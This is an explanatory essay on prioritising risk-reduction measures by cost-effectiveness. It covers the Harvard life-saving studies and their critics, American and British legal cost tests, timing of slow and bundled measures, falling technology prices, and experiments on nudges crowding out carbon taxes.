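Tammy Tengs and her colleagues at the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis tried to measure how much American society was losing by choosing badly among ways to save lives. They began by collecting published cost estimates for 587 ways of preventing early death, and adjusted them to common definitions where possible. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995) reports a median cost of $42,000 per year of life saved. The median was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8 million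 for the control of toxic substances. Some measures saved more money than they cost, and others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved.

In a later report for the National Center for Policy Analysis, Tengs tested the rival ranking rules on ten of these measures. The country was spending $210 million a year on them, and she calculated how many years of life that money would save if officials funded the measures in a different order. She assumed that officials could fund part of a programme.

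| What comes first | What the money pays for | Years of life saved per year |
|---|---|---|
| Existing pattern of spending | Parts of several programmes | 7,645 |
| Programmes that save the most years | Smoking advice in pregnancy; 61% of heart transplants | 8,357 |
| Cheapest programmes | Nine programmes in full; 26% of heart transplants | 8,367 |
| Programmes that affect the most people | Three programmes in full; 50% of heart transplants | 8,999 |
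| Programmes that save the most years per dollar | Three programmes in full; 61% of heart transplants | 9,325 |

Cost-first and impact-first spending saved almost the same number of years of life, and ranking by years saved per dollar saved about 11% more than either. Officials who started with the most effective programmes ran out of money before reaching sickle cell screening for all black newborns, which would have cost only $227,000 and saved 961 years of life. Officials who started with the cheapest programmes funded the screening, but they also spent nearly $160 million on other measures, such as seat belts in school buses, that together saved only about 80 years. Spending the same money on transplants would have saved about 1,000 years.

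The gap between the rules is fairly small here because every ranking includes smoking advice for pregnant women, which saves 6,568 years and more money than it costs. The choice of rule matters more when the cheapest measures are not the most effective.

Tengs and John Graham, the director of the Harvard centre, had done the same exercise on a larger scale in 1996. They used the 185 measures with national figures for cost and effect, and asked experts how widely each was in use. The measures cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. Spending the same sum on the most cost-effective measures would have saved 1,230,000 years of life, which works out to about 60,000 more lives saved a year. That would have meant funding every measure that cost less than about $600,000 per year of life saved and none that cost more. In a similar exercise on 139 government regulations, which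 cost $4.11 billion a year, reallocating the money would have raised the years of life saved from 94,000 to 211,000.

### Money that was never spent

Graham told Congress that this pattern of spending amounted to "statistical murder", and supporters of regulatory reform used the 60,000 lives as evidence against federal rules. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, argues that some of the money Tengs and Graham reallocated was never being spent. Ninety of the 185 measures were environmental rules, and the EPA had never put 79 of them into effect, often rejecting them because they cost too much. Yet Tengs said that the study treated only 20 of the 185 measures as completely unused. The study must therefore have counted spending on at least 59 rules that were never in effect.

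Tengs explained that experts thought some companies had adopted the controls voluntarily. Heinzerling finds this hard to believe of measures that cost millions of dollars for each year of life saved and bring the company little benefit. In *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response*, she says that Tengs and Graham had still not disclosed which rules they counted as in use, or how widely. She also found the same measure listed more than once, with controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants appearing five times.

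These errors weaken the result for regulations more than they weaken the headline figure. The environmental rules probably make up most of the 139 regulations, so the claim that better choices would have doubled the years saved relies on doubtful data. But regulations accounted for only about a fifth of the $21.4 billion. Heinzerling herself points out that more than half of the potential gain came from medicine, and less than 2% from moving money among the EPA's programmes. The larger study is therefore better evidence that Americans missed cheap ways to save lives through medicine than that environmental rules were killing people.

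Heinzerling also objects to what Tengs and Graham counted. They left out nonfatal illnesses and damage to nature, though preventing these is among the main reasons for controlling pollution. They counted years of life rather than lives, so saving an old person counted for less than saving a young one. They also discounted future years by 5% a year. At that rate, if a measure lets someone live to 77 instead of dying at 35, the 42 extra years count as about 17, and the last of them counts as an eighth of a year.

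At a discount rate of 5% a year, a billion deaths in 500 years' time count for less than one death today. Tengs defended discounting with the Keeler-Cretin paradox, which holds that without discounting, it would always be better to invest the money and save more lives later, so nobody would ever save anyone. Heinzerling answers that the cost of saving a life may rise too, and that some harms, such as a cancer caused by today's pollution, can't be prevented later at any price. Her answer is convincing for harms already under way, because waiting to prevent them isn't an option.

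### Why a test for each rule does not set priorities

Even with perfect data, it is unclear who could have moved the money from one risk to another. Driesen (2001), in *Getting Our Priorities Straight*, distinguishes three decisions: which problems to address, in what order, and how strictly to regulate each one. Cost-benefit tests of individual rules affect strictness. If the EPA relaxes a rule for chemical plants, their owners keep the savings. The government can't make them spend the money on safer cars or childhood vaccines, however many more lives that would save.

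The ranking rule from the knapsack problem assumes a single budget, but companies' spending on compliance is not a single budget. The EPA's staff and money are, and Driesen notes that reformers paid little attention to how the agency used them. American law already contained several rules for setting the agency's priorities. Congress told the EPA to deal with large sources of toxic air pollution before small ones, and to list waste sites for clean-up according to their relative risk. These rules mostly put the worst problems first, and Driesen complains that reformers never examined whether they worked.

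A cost-benefit test can make priorities worse by using up an agency's time. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the EPA had to weigh costs and benefits before restricting a chemical. Driesen writes that this requirement gave industry a reason to withhold data and led to defeats in court. In 1991, a federal appeals court overturned the agency's ban on most asbestos products, partly because it rejected the EPA's cost-benefit analysis. The agency restricted only a handful of the more than 10,000 chemicals that might have needed regulation.

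Driesen's argument doesn't make cost irrelevant, because an agency still has to decide whether a rule is worth having. In The Environmental Forum's *Is It Moral To Create Markets In Human Health And Lives?* (2004), the economist Maureen Cropper cites a limit on arsenic in drinking water that cost households on small water systems about $350 a year. She thinks it would be immoral to impose that cost without asking how much safer the limit made them. The economist Frank Ackerman replies that freedom from harmful pollution is a right, like freedom from slavery, and that nobody should have to buy it. He adds that plausible estimates of the arsenic rule's benefits ran from almost nothing to more than $1 billion a year, too wide a range to base a decision on.

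Legislatures and courts have taken both sides of this argument. Their rules fall into four patterns, which treat rare, severe risks very differently.

### Weighing cost against expected harm

American courts often consider the cost of a precaution after an accident, when they decide whether someone was negligent. The best-known test comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York harbour after a tug's crew adjusted its mooring lines, drifted into a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The bargee, who should have been looking after it, had been ashore for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if

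B < P × L.

The harbour was crowded with wartime traffic, and keeping a man on board during working hours was a modest burden, so the owner had to bear part of the loss.

Hand's formula compares the cost of a precaution with the whole expected loss, as if the precaution would remove all of it. Economists now usually compare the cost with the fall in expected loss, which is the same test as the break-even reduction. By that test, the organisation in the earlier example would not be negligent in leaving risk P alone if the event's yearly probability is 0.0025, but would be if it is 0.01. A court would have to choose between these figures after the catastrophe, when it is hard to judge fairly how likely the event had seemed beforehand.

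Liability also gives a company little incentive to prevent a loss larger than it could pay for. Suppose the loss has a yearly probability of 0.01 and the company's total assets are 500. The most it can lose in court is 500, so its expected liability without the fix is only 5 a year. The fix costs 10, so the company saves money by being negligent, even though others stand to lose 10,000. Compulsory insurance or regulation before the event can close this gap in a way that a damages award can't.

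### Gross disproportion

British safety law favours taking the precaution. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a miner had died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The law required the Board to keep roadways secure unless this was not "reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal held that the Board could rely on this exception only if it showed that the money, time and trouble needed to prevent the collapse would have been grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Board argued that it could not afford to support every roadway, but it lost because it had not shown that supporting this one would have been grossly disproportionate.

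Parliament used the same phrase in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which still governs most British workplaces and makes the employer prove that a further precaution was not reasonably practicable. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, has not fixed a ratio of cost to benefit. Its guidance for nuclear sites starts from evidence it gave to the Sizewell B power station inquiry in the 1980s. That evidence suggested that costs of up to three times the benefit could be justified for risks to workers. For risks to the public, the suggested factor was two when the risk is low and ten when it is high.

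The factor makes the largest difference when nobody knows the probability. Risk P's fix passes an ordinary cost-benefit test if the event happens at least once in 300 years on average. A factor of three lowers that threshold to once in 900 years, and a factor of ten lowers it to once in 3,000. An employer that thinks the event happens between once in 400 years and once in 2,000 could refuse the fix under the Hand formula but would have to buy it at a factor of ten.

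The drawback of this protection is that the factor also applies to small risks. At a factor of three, the organisation would have to buy all five fixes in the earlier table. It would spend 23, and the last 13 would remove only 9.8 of expected loss. Having a budget of only 10 would not excuse it, because an employer's ability to pay doesn't count in deciding what is reasonably practicable. The British standard determines when employers can stop buying fixes, but lets them decide which to buy first.

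### Where the law excludes cost

Some American statutes bar regulators from considering cost when they decide how much safety to require. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set national limits for common air pollutants at the level "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court held unanimously that the agency may not consider cost when it sets these limits. States can consider cost later, when they choose which polluters must cut emissions.

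A regulator that is barred from considering cost can still leave some risk in place if it judges that people are safe enough. In a book written before he joined the court, Justice Stephen Breyer criticised costly efforts to remove the last traces of pollution. He still agreed with the result in *Whitman*, and pointed out that the EPA has to judge which risks are serious enough to matter.

Whether the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may consider cost depends on whether a plant is already adequately safe. The NRC must ensure "adequate protection" of the public, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that it may not consider cost in doing so. The NRC then rewrote its backfit rule, which governs changes to approved reactors. It must require any change needed for adequate protection, whatever the cost. It may require further safety improvements only when they are substantial and justify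 the expense.

After a tsunami overtopped the sea wall at Fukushima in 2011, the NRC used both parts of the rule. It treated portable pumps and generators as necessary for adequate protection and ordered them without a cost-benefit test. Its staff also recommended filters that would trap radioactive material if operators had to vent a damaged reactor similar in design to Fukushima's. The filters would matter only in an extremely rare accident. The staff's figures alone did not show that the benefits exceeded the cost, but the staff argued that other considerations, such as the uncertainty about severe accidents, justified the filters. In 2013 the commissioners declined to order them, and in 2015 they dropped the idea of a rule requiring them.

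Both measures addressed the same kind of catastrophe, so its severity did not determine which test applied. Under such a law, a regulator that wants to protect people from a very unlikely disaster has to call existing protection inadequate. Once it has accepted the plant as safe enough, any further measure must pass the cost test that risk P's fix fails.

### Where cost comes before the decision to regulate

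In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the EPA should have considered cost before deciding to regulate toxic emissions from power stations. The Clean Air Act told the agency to regulate these emissions if it found this "appropriate and necessary". The EPA decided that mercury and other emissions were dangerous enough to regulate, and did not consider cost until it set the limits. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the EPA had considered cost at that later stage, when it knew what the limits would be and could estimate their cost.

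Such a test can undercount harms that are hard to measure. The EPA put the rule's annual cost at $9.6 billion and the annual benefits of cutting the toxic emissions at only $4 million to $6 million. The benefit estimate covered little more than lower intelligence in children whose families ate freshwater fish they had caught, because the agency could not put a value on most of the other effects. The EPA also estimated that the equipment used to cut these emissions would prevent $37 billion to $90 billion a year of harm from fine particles, but the court left open whether such side benefits count.

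The court did not require a formal cost-benefit analysis, so the EPA could still give weight to effects that have no market price. The EPA reaffirmed its decision in 2016 after considering cost. But this rule puts preventing a rare catastrophe at a disadvantage, because the cost of prevention is certain and companies will supply the estimates, while the catastrophe's probability is disputed and most of its consequences have no market price.

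Congress chose the opposite order for chemicals when it amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016. Under the amended law, the EPA first decides whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, without considering cost, and considers cost only when choosing the restrictions. In 2024, 33 years after the appeals court's decision, the EPA banned chrysotile asbestos, the last type still in commercial use in the country. The change in order was a large part of what made the ban possible.

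### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The United States has since moved closer to letting cost decide. In January 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to identify at least ten existing rules for repeal whenever they proposed a new one. The total cost of new rules that fiscal year, minus the savings from repeals, had to be well below zero. The order exempts some areas, such as national security and immigration. In other areas, it limits the cost of rules regardless of their benefits. An agency would have to find savings elsewhere at least equal to a new rule's cost, even if the rule would prevent three times that much harm.

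The order also withdrew the government's 2023 guidance on cost-benefit analysis, which discounted future benefits at 2% a year, and restored the 2003 version, which normally uses 3% and 7%. Preventing a $1 billion loss 100 years from now is worth about $138 million today at 2%, $52 million at 3% and $1.2 million at 7%. The 2003 version also lets analysts show results at a lower rate when a rule affects future generations, but they have less reason to treat those as the main results.

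In April 2025, Trump told agencies to review their rules against ten Supreme Court decisions and repeal any that were unlawful. The list included *Michigan v. EPA* but not *Whitman*. In January 2026, starting with a rule on gas turbines, the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone because it considered the estimates too uncertain, but it still estimated what companies would pay. Reductions in fine particles had accounted for nearly all the measured benefits of the mercury rule, so a similar rule would now show billions of dollars in costs and only a few million in benefits. Uncertainty about a benefit is a reason to give a range, and omitting the benefit has the same effect on the total as valuing it at zero.

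Some changes were made mainly for reasons other than cost. In February 2026, the EPA withdrew its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, chiefly because it concluded that the Clean Air Act gave it no authority to regulate vehicle emissions to address global climate change. In 1990, the agency's scientific advisers had ranked climate change among the most serious environmental problems. Congress had barred spending on the problem in some of the following years, which Driesen cites as an example of legislators setting priorities through the budget.

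Nuclear regulators are reconsidering how far operators should reduce small risks. An order of May 2025 gave the NRC eighteen months to rewrite its rules and directed it to weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. The order also required the commission to reconsider the principle that operators should keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limit. The principle resembles the British standard but lacks its requirement of gross disproportion. In January 2026, the Department of Energy decided to remove the principle from its own directives. Without it, operators at the department's sites who meet the dose limit have no general duty to consider reducing doses further, even when doing so would be cheap.

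## When should an expensive measure come before a cheap one?

The rankings so far assume that a fix has a known price, that it reduces risk at once, and that neither its price nor the reduction depends on what else the organisation has bought. When these assumptions hold, an expensive fix should come before a cheap one only if it removes more risk per unit of cost. They fail for measures that take years to put in place, work only in combination, or get cheaper as people use them. Ranking such measures by risk reduction per unit of cost can give the wrong order even when every figure is correct.

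### Slow measures

Economists have studied slow measures most closely in climate policy, where governments often use a marginal abatement cost curve to choose among ways of cutting emissions. The curve is a row of blocks, one for each measure, such as insulating houses or replacing coal plants with wind farms. A block's width shows how many tonnes of emissions the measure could avoid each year, and its height shows the cost per tonne. The blocks run from the cheapest per tonne to the most expensive, so a government that works along the row ranks measures by reduction per unit cost. The consultancy McKinsey made these curves popular from 2007, and the World Bank has drawn them for many countries.

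A government with a target for a certain year can adopt the cheapest measures first until they add up to the target, and ignore the rest. *Marginal abatement cost curves and the optimal timing of mitigation measures* (Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte, 2013) shows that this can put a later target out of reach. For example, an agency might have to reduce a risk by 6 units by the end of year 8, and by 10 units by the end of year 10. Cheap measures cost 1 per unit and work quickly, but can supply only 6 units. An expensive measure costs 3 per unit and adds only 1 unit a year, however much the agency spends.

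| Plan | Reduction by year 8 | Spent by year 8 | Reduction by year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap measures only, then the expensive one from year 9 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Expensive measure from year 7, alongside cheap ones | 6 | 10 | 10 |

Anyone who checked progress in year 8 would prefer the first plan, which has achieved the same reduction for 6 instead of 10. Yet it can't meet the second target, because the expensive measure adds only 2 more units in the two years left. If *R* is the final target, *K* the most that quick measures can supply and *v* the yearly speed of the slow one, the slow measure must start at least

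(*R* − *K*) ÷ *v*

years before the deadline. Here that is (10 − 6) ÷ 1, or four years, so work must begin at the start of year 7. The price of the slow measure does not appear in the formula. If the target has to be met, the start date would be the same at a price of 3 or 30, and the same is true of slow research, including some research on AI safety.

Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte's model covers the years 2000 to 2050, in an economy that would otherwise emit 5 billion tonnes a year. A "cheap" measure costs $30 a tonne and can avoid up to 1.5 billion tonnes a year, but takes 25 years to reach that level. A "deep" measure costs $60 a tonne and can avoid up to 3.5 billion tonnes a year, but takes 70 years to reach that level. The cheapest way to cut emissions by 75% by 2050 in the model is to start the deep measure in 2006 and the cheap one in 2026.

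If the government also has a 2020 target of cutting 0.75 billion tonnes a year, the deep measure alone meets it for $112 billion. A government that considered only 2020 could meet the same target for $28 billion, mostly with the cheap measure. But if it then started the deep measure in 2021, the two measures together would avoid only 3 billion tonnes a year by 2050, below the target of 3.75 billion.

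The cheap measure starts as late as 2026 in this plan only because the target is for a single year. Tonnes avoided before then don't count toward the target, and the model discounts later costs by 5% a year, so waiting is cheaper. When Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte instead capped total emissions over the whole period, at the same 175 billion tonnes that the first plan produced, the cheap measure came first. The deep one still had to start in 2023, four years before the cheap one reached its limit. The cost fell from $630 billion to $390 billion. Under a much tighter cap of about 130 billion tonnes, both measures had to start immediately.

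Most risks are more like the cap than the single-year target, because each year of exposure adds to the chance of a catastrophe. For these risks, the model supports starting slow measures early but gives little reason to delay quick, cheap ones.

Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte assumed how quickly measures could spread because they had no reliable data on real ones. *Marginal Abatement Cost Curves and Quality of Emission Reductions* applies the argument to a real curve for Brazil in 2030. A government that worked through the curve from the cheapest measure to the most expensive would spend too little on clean transport, which is slow to build but could avoid a great deal of emissions, and too much on making refineries more efficient, which is cheap but can avoid only a limited amount.

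### Paying more to go faster

A fixed limit on how fast a measure can be carried out is a simplification, since people can usually speed it up by paying more. Suppose a country has to renovate 10 districts in ten years. Builders and equipment are scarce, so each year's cost is the square of the number of districts renovated that year. Renovating one district a year costs 10 in total, while renovating five in each of the last two years costs 25 + 25 = 50.

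Vogt-Schilb, Meunier and Hallegatte (2017), in *When starting with the most expensive option makes sense*, build rising costs of this kind into a model of long-lived equipment, such as power plants and insulation. A new piece of equipment avoids emissions, and it also means there is less to build in a hurry later. In the cheapest overall plan, the most that a government should pay per tonne now is

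carbon price + yearly rise in the value of the equipment,

where the carbon price is the value of avoiding one tonne of emissions today. Early in the transition, the value of the equipment may still be rising, and paying more than the carbon price then makes sense. The effect is strongest in sectors where a lot of work remains or where the equipment is expensive.

In a simulation of seven sectors that used cost data from the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, spending $25 to avoid a tonne of emissions in industry could be better than spending $15 to avoid a tonne in buildings. A conventional model based on cost curves produced almost the same carbon price, but in its first-year plan, spending was $100 billion and emissions fell by up to 12 billion tonnes, about 40% of the world's total, which no economy could achieve in a year. In the simulation, which accounted for long-lived equipment, first-year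 spending was $300 billion and emissions fell by less than 1 billion tonnes.

The result depends on how far emissions must fall. Vogt-Schilb and colleagues assume that every sector must eventually stop emitting, so the only question is when each sector should start. In an interview, *Proper use of the abatement cost to steer the transition*, Hallegatte (2023) says that ranking by cost per tonne would be perfectly appropriate for a cut of about 10%. A government with that goal could leave the expensive sectors alone, but one aiming for nearly zero emissions has to cut emissions there too. For that government, making petrol cars slightly more efficient is a poor start because they will always emit something.

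There is also a risk that the later target will be dropped. In the two-target example, starting the slow measure in year 7 costs 4 more by year 8, and that money is wasted if nobody needs the last 4 units. If the target stays, the early start costs 6 more by year 10 but avoids the loss from missing it. Suppose that loss is 46, so that the early start gains 40. If *q* is the probability that the target stays, the early start is worthwhile when

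40*q* > 4(1 − *q*),

which means when *q* is above about 9%. The agency can therefore think the later target will probably be dropped and still be right to begin. If missing the target would cost only 8, the early start would gain just 2, and *q* would have to be above 67%.

### Measures that work only together

Suppose a town can build a sea wall against floods in two halves that cost 5 each. One half alone removes no risk, because water flows around the end, but the whole wall reduces expected loss by 30. A planner who scores the halves separately gives each a ratio of 0 and puts both at the bottom of the list. The whole wall has a ratio of 30 ÷ 10 = 3, which would put it above every fix in the earlier table of five risks. A budget of 10 could pay for the wall, which removes 30, or the fixes for Q and R, which together remove 23.5.

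The ratio of risk removed to cost also changes as the work goes on. Once the first half is built, the second half removes 30 units of risk at a cost of 5, a ratio of 6. A town that stops after the first half because money is short gives up the best purchase available to it.

A milder form of the problem arises when two routes to the same accident are open. For example, an intruder is sure to try both doors of a building, each unlocked door lets the intruder in nine times out of ten, and a break-in costs 100. A secure lock costs 5 per door.

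| Doors locked | Chance of a break-in | Expected loss | Risk removed by the latest lock | Its ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.99 | 99 | – | – |
| One | 0.90 | 90 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 90 | 18 |

Either lock alone has a ratio of 1.8 and ranks just below R's fix, which has a ratio of 1.88. Together, the locks remove 99 at a cost of 10, a ratio of 9.9, so the planner needs to calculate the ratio for the pair.

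One fix can also reduce the value of another. Q's fix leaves an expected loss of 4. A second fix of the same quality and price would remove 80% of that, or 3.2, so its ratio would be 0.53 instead of 2.67. Adding up separate scores undervalues the locks and overvalues the second fix for Q.

Todinov (2014), in *Optimal allocation of limited resources among discrete risk-reduction options*, gives an example in which scoring each option separately doesn't help to choose between them. Three parallel pipelines carry water to a plant, each made of three old sections in a row. A pipeline delivers water only if all three of its sections work, but the plant needs only one working pipeline. An old section has a 60% chance of lasting the year, and a new one has a 95% chance. The operator can afford three new sections. All nine old sections are identical, so replacing any one of them scores the same.

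| Where the three new sections go | Chance that the plant keeps its water | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| No replacements | 52% | 48% |
| One in each pipeline | 71% | 29% |
| Two in one pipeline, one in another | 76% | 24% |
| All in one pipeline | 91% | 9% |

Putting three new sections in one pipeline removes more risk than putting one in each of three pipelines, for the same money. A pipeline with one new section is still likely to fail at one of its old ones. The first new section in a pipeline lowers the chance of failure by about 8 percentage points, the second by 12 and the third by 19. Three in one pipeline therefore remove about 39 points of risk, compared with a total of about 24 when they are spread across three.

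Todinov proves a general version of this. When parts are interchangeable and fail independently, and one working branch is enough, the most reliable arrangement puts the best parts together in one branch, the next best in another, and so on. To see why, take two branches, *a* and *b*, with *a* at least as reliable as *b*. Suppose *a* contains a part with reliability *x*, while the matching part in *b* has a higher reliability, *y*. Let *A* and *B* be the chances that all the other parts in each branch work. The chance that both branches fail is

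(1 − *Ax*)(1 − *By*) = 1 − (*Ax* + *By*) + *ABxy*.

Swapping the two parts leaves *ABxy* unchanged and raises *Ax* + *By* by (*A* − *B*)(*y* − *x*). This is positive because *y* is greater than *x*, and *A* must be greater than *B* for branch *a* to be at least as reliable as branch *b* despite its worse part. The swap therefore makes failure less likely, and the operator can keep swapping until no such pair is left. This can reduce risk without buying new parts.

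The advice changes if the plant needs all three pipelines. The chance that all nine sections work is about 1% with no replacements and 4% with three, no matter which three are replaced. An operator therefore has to know how the system fails before choosing what to replace, and a list of parts and prices doesn't include that.

Recalculating the scores after each purchase would solve the pipeline problem. After the first replacement, the best second one is in the same pipeline, where it lowers the chance of failure by 12 points instead of 6 or 7. Recalculating would not solve the sea wall problem, because the first half of the wall scores 0 and the planner never buys it. The planner has to consider the whole wall from the start. Checking every bundle of fixes quickly becomes impractical, since five fixes form 31 possible bundles and twenty form more than a million, so engineers have to pick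 out the bundles that matter. In one of Todinov's examples, a railway signalling system also requires staff training and better communications, and a planner should price all three as one item.

### Prices that fall with use

The price of a measure can also depend on how much of it people have already bought. In *The Cost of Reducing Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, Gillingham and Stock (2018) distinguish a measure's static cost, which covers the life of one project started today, from its dynamic cost, which also includes the project's effect on the cost of later projects.

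A review of more than 50 economic studies compared the static costs of climate measures, which leave out any effect a measure has on future costs. Planting forests cost $1 to $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, while subsidies cost $140 to $2,100 for solar panels and $350 to $640 for electric cars. The Obama administration had estimated the damage from a tonne at about $46. By that standard, planting forests was worth the money and the subsidies were not. But many of the cheapest measures could avoid only a small amount of emissions, and the technologies that could replace fossil fuels on a large scale were among the most expensive.

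The fix with the lower price today can have the higher total cost. For example, fix A always costs 30 per unit, while fix B costs 50 per unit for the first 10 units and 20 after that, because its makers have learned to produce it more cheaply. An organisation that needs 100 units can buy A throughout for 3,000, or B throughout for (10 × 50) + (90 × 20) = 2,300. If it compares only today's prices each time, it will always buy A. B's price will then stay at 50, partly because nobody has bought it, and every new comparison will seem to confirm that B is too expensive.

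The first 10 units of B cost 200 more than 10 units of A, but each later unit costs 10 less. B is therefore the better choice only if the organisation needs more than 20 further units, or 30 in all.

Gillingham and Stock describe several ways that buying now can lower costs later. Manufacturers learn from experience and build larger factories, and higher sales encourage research that competitors can also use. Some products become more useful as more people own them. For instance, each new electric car makes it a little more profitable to install charging stations, which makes the next car more convenient. Long-lived investments also limit later choices. Replacing a coal plant with a gas plant cuts emissions cheaply today, but the owner may be reluctant to abandon the gas plant when something cleaner becomes affordable.

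Solar power is the best-known case. Panel sales began to grow around 2002, and generous subsidies in Germany and California later pushed them up further. Prices fell fastest after about 2007, dropping by two-thirds between 2010 and 2015. Hallegatte recalls that solar and wind power looked expensive on the first cost curves in 2007, so anyone who followed the curves would have avoided them. By 2025, power from new solar plants cost $44 per megawatt-hour, 89% less than in 2010, according to International Renewable Energy Agency figures in TaiyangNews' *IRENA*. Dardour and Zamora (2026) report that large batteries cost about 95% less than in 2010.

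The order of events suggests that subsidies helped to bring panel prices down, but it doesn't show by how much, since panels had been getting cheaper for decades. Gillingham and Stock cite an early version of the economist Gerarden's *Demanding Innovation*, which models competition among panel makers. It found that subsidies led firms to innovate, and that counting this innovation raised the subsidies' long-run benefits to society by at least 22%. This increase is substantial but far too small on its own to justify paying $2,100 a tonne. For electric cars, Gillingham and Stock knew of no comparable study, only a similar pattern of subsidies followed by falling battery prices.

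German subsidies also made solar panels cheaper for the whole world, so much of the benefit went to people who had not paid for it. A company or city that buys an expensive measure early may therefore lose money even when the purchase is good for society as a whole. This is a reason for governments to share the early cost, and it makes "buy it now and it will get cheaper" weaker advice for a small buyer than for a large one.

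### What cost-effectiveness analysis can include

These arguments show that analysts should compare whole plans, including bundles of measures, over a long enough period, not that they should prefer a measure because it is expensive. They can make this comparison with cost-effectiveness analysis. For climate policy, Hallegatte likewise recommends minimising the cost of the whole transition instead of picking the measures with the lowest cost per tonne.

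Vogt-Schilb and colleagues show that, in theory, companies would start the slow and expensive measures at the right time without a central plan if a government announced a rising carbon price for the coming decades and investors fully believed it. But a government can't easily bind its successors, and a company that looks only at today's carbon price will wait. Vogt-Schilb and Hallegatte suggest separate targets for slow sectors as a substitute, such as the European Union's goal of getting 20% of its energy from renewables by 2020. They also warn that very narrow targets encourage lobbying, because the government has to decide which technologies should get them.

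Comparing whole plans requires more information than a ranking does, and even the simpler figures are often disputed. Engineers had estimated that insulating American homes would save more than it cost. In a randomised trial that Gillingham and Stock describe, the work cost more than it saved, at about $350 per tonne of emissions avoided. Kotchen, Rising and Wagner (2023) found that the IPCC's cost estimates, which are built up from individual measures, are considerably lower than those in leading economic models. Estimates of how fast a measure can spread, or how far its price will fall, are even less certain.

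Some expensive projects never become cheap, though supporters of almost any project can say that it will. Nuclear power received large research subsidies for decades while the cost of building plants went up. Sealing leaks in gas pipes means digging up roads and replacing the pipes, a familiar process whose cost will probably stay about the same in the near future. Even renewables can become more expensive. Balkan Green Energy News (2026) reports that the costs of hydropower, geothermal and concentrated solar power all rose in 2025. Today's cost per unit of risk removed is the right basis for ranking a measure like sealing pipes, which is quick to carry out, works on its own and has a stable price.

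## Do cheap measures displace larger ones?

A cheap fix that is good value on its own may still do harm if people who adopt it then refuse to pay for a larger one while most of the risk remains. Researchers call this crowding out. It differs from the earlier example, where turning down a second fix for Q is sensible because little risk is left to remove.

Suppose a cheap fix removes *r* of expected loss and a larger one would remove *R*, and adopting the cheap one lowers the probability that people will adopt the larger one by *d*. Leaving aside what the fixes cost, the cheap one makes things worse if

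*d* × *R* > *r*.

In the earlier table, S's fix removes 1.8 and Q's removes 16. Buying S's fix first therefore does more harm than good if it lowers the chance of buying Q's by more than 1.8 ÷ 16, or about 11 percentage points. If the larger fix removes a hundred times as much risk as the cheap one, a drop of just over one point is enough. Most of the evidence on the size of *d* comes from climate policy.

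### A carbon tax and a painless alternative

In 2019, the behavioural researchers David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six experiments on whether a cheap climate policy reduces support for an expensive one. The expensive policy was a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Under the cheap one, electricity companies would enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless the households opted out. This is a "nudge", a change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option open.

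In the first experiment, 201 people recruited online imagined that they were policymakers. Half could only accept or reject the tax. The others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. Support for the tax was 70% among those offered only the tax and 55% among those also offered the nudge.

Later experiments varied the description of the tax, the order of the questions and the type of participant. The table shows support for the carbon tax in each comparison.

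| Comparison | People | Tax alone, or asked about first | Nudge also offered, or asked about first | 95% range for the fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 201 | 70% | 55% | 2 to 29 |
| Repeat | 401 | 72% | 63% | −1 to 18 |
| Repeat, stressing the tax's cost to households | 399 | 46% | 38% | −2 to 18 |
| New sample, stressing the tax's cost to households | 402 | 45% | 26% | 10 to 28 |
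| Order of questions varied | 409 | 61% | 43% | 9 to 28 |
| Order varied, public policy graduates | 321 | 76% | 59% | 7 to 27 |
| Order varied, new sample | 379 | 70% | 60% | −1 to 19 |

Support for the tax fell in all seven comparisons, although in three of them the fall could be due to chance. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein estimate the combined effect at 0.30 standard deviations, which is about 15 percentage points when half of people would otherwise support the tax. A fall of that size matters most when opinion is closely divided. In the first experiment a majority still supported the tax, but in a later one support fell from 61% to 43% when people answered the question about the nudge first.

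The public policy graduates were alumni of Carnegie Mellon University, and more than half of the full sample of 641 had held jobs in which they influenced policy. They showed the effect despite their training. A nudge to enrol workers in a savings plan similarly cut support for expanding social security from 59% to 41% among the general public. Among the graduates, support fell from 64% to 54%, which could be due to chance.

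Support for the carbon tax was 44% whether or not the researchers also offered the pension nudge, which has nothing to do with the climate. This suggests that the climate nudge did not reduce support for the tax simply because people dislike adopting two policies at once. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the climate nudge, so in these experiments an advocate who wanted both policies would have done better to propose the tax first.

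Another explanation is that people overestimate what the cheap policy can do. Participants generally rated the nudge as at least as effective as the tax, although the tax would cut emissions far more. In the last experiment, one group learned that the nudge would have only a small effect and that most emissions came from other sources. In this group, 72% supported the tax, compared with 60% of those who considered the nudge without this information. Support for the nudge hardly changed (79% compared with 82%). Telling people that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes raised support for the carbon tax by about as much, to 73%.

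Even people who knew that the tax was more effective were less willing to adopt it when the nudge was available, so overestimating the nudge can't be the whole explanation. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein suggest that people who want to avoid a painful policy are tempted to exaggerate how well a painless one works, and that giving them plain information when they decide makes this harder.

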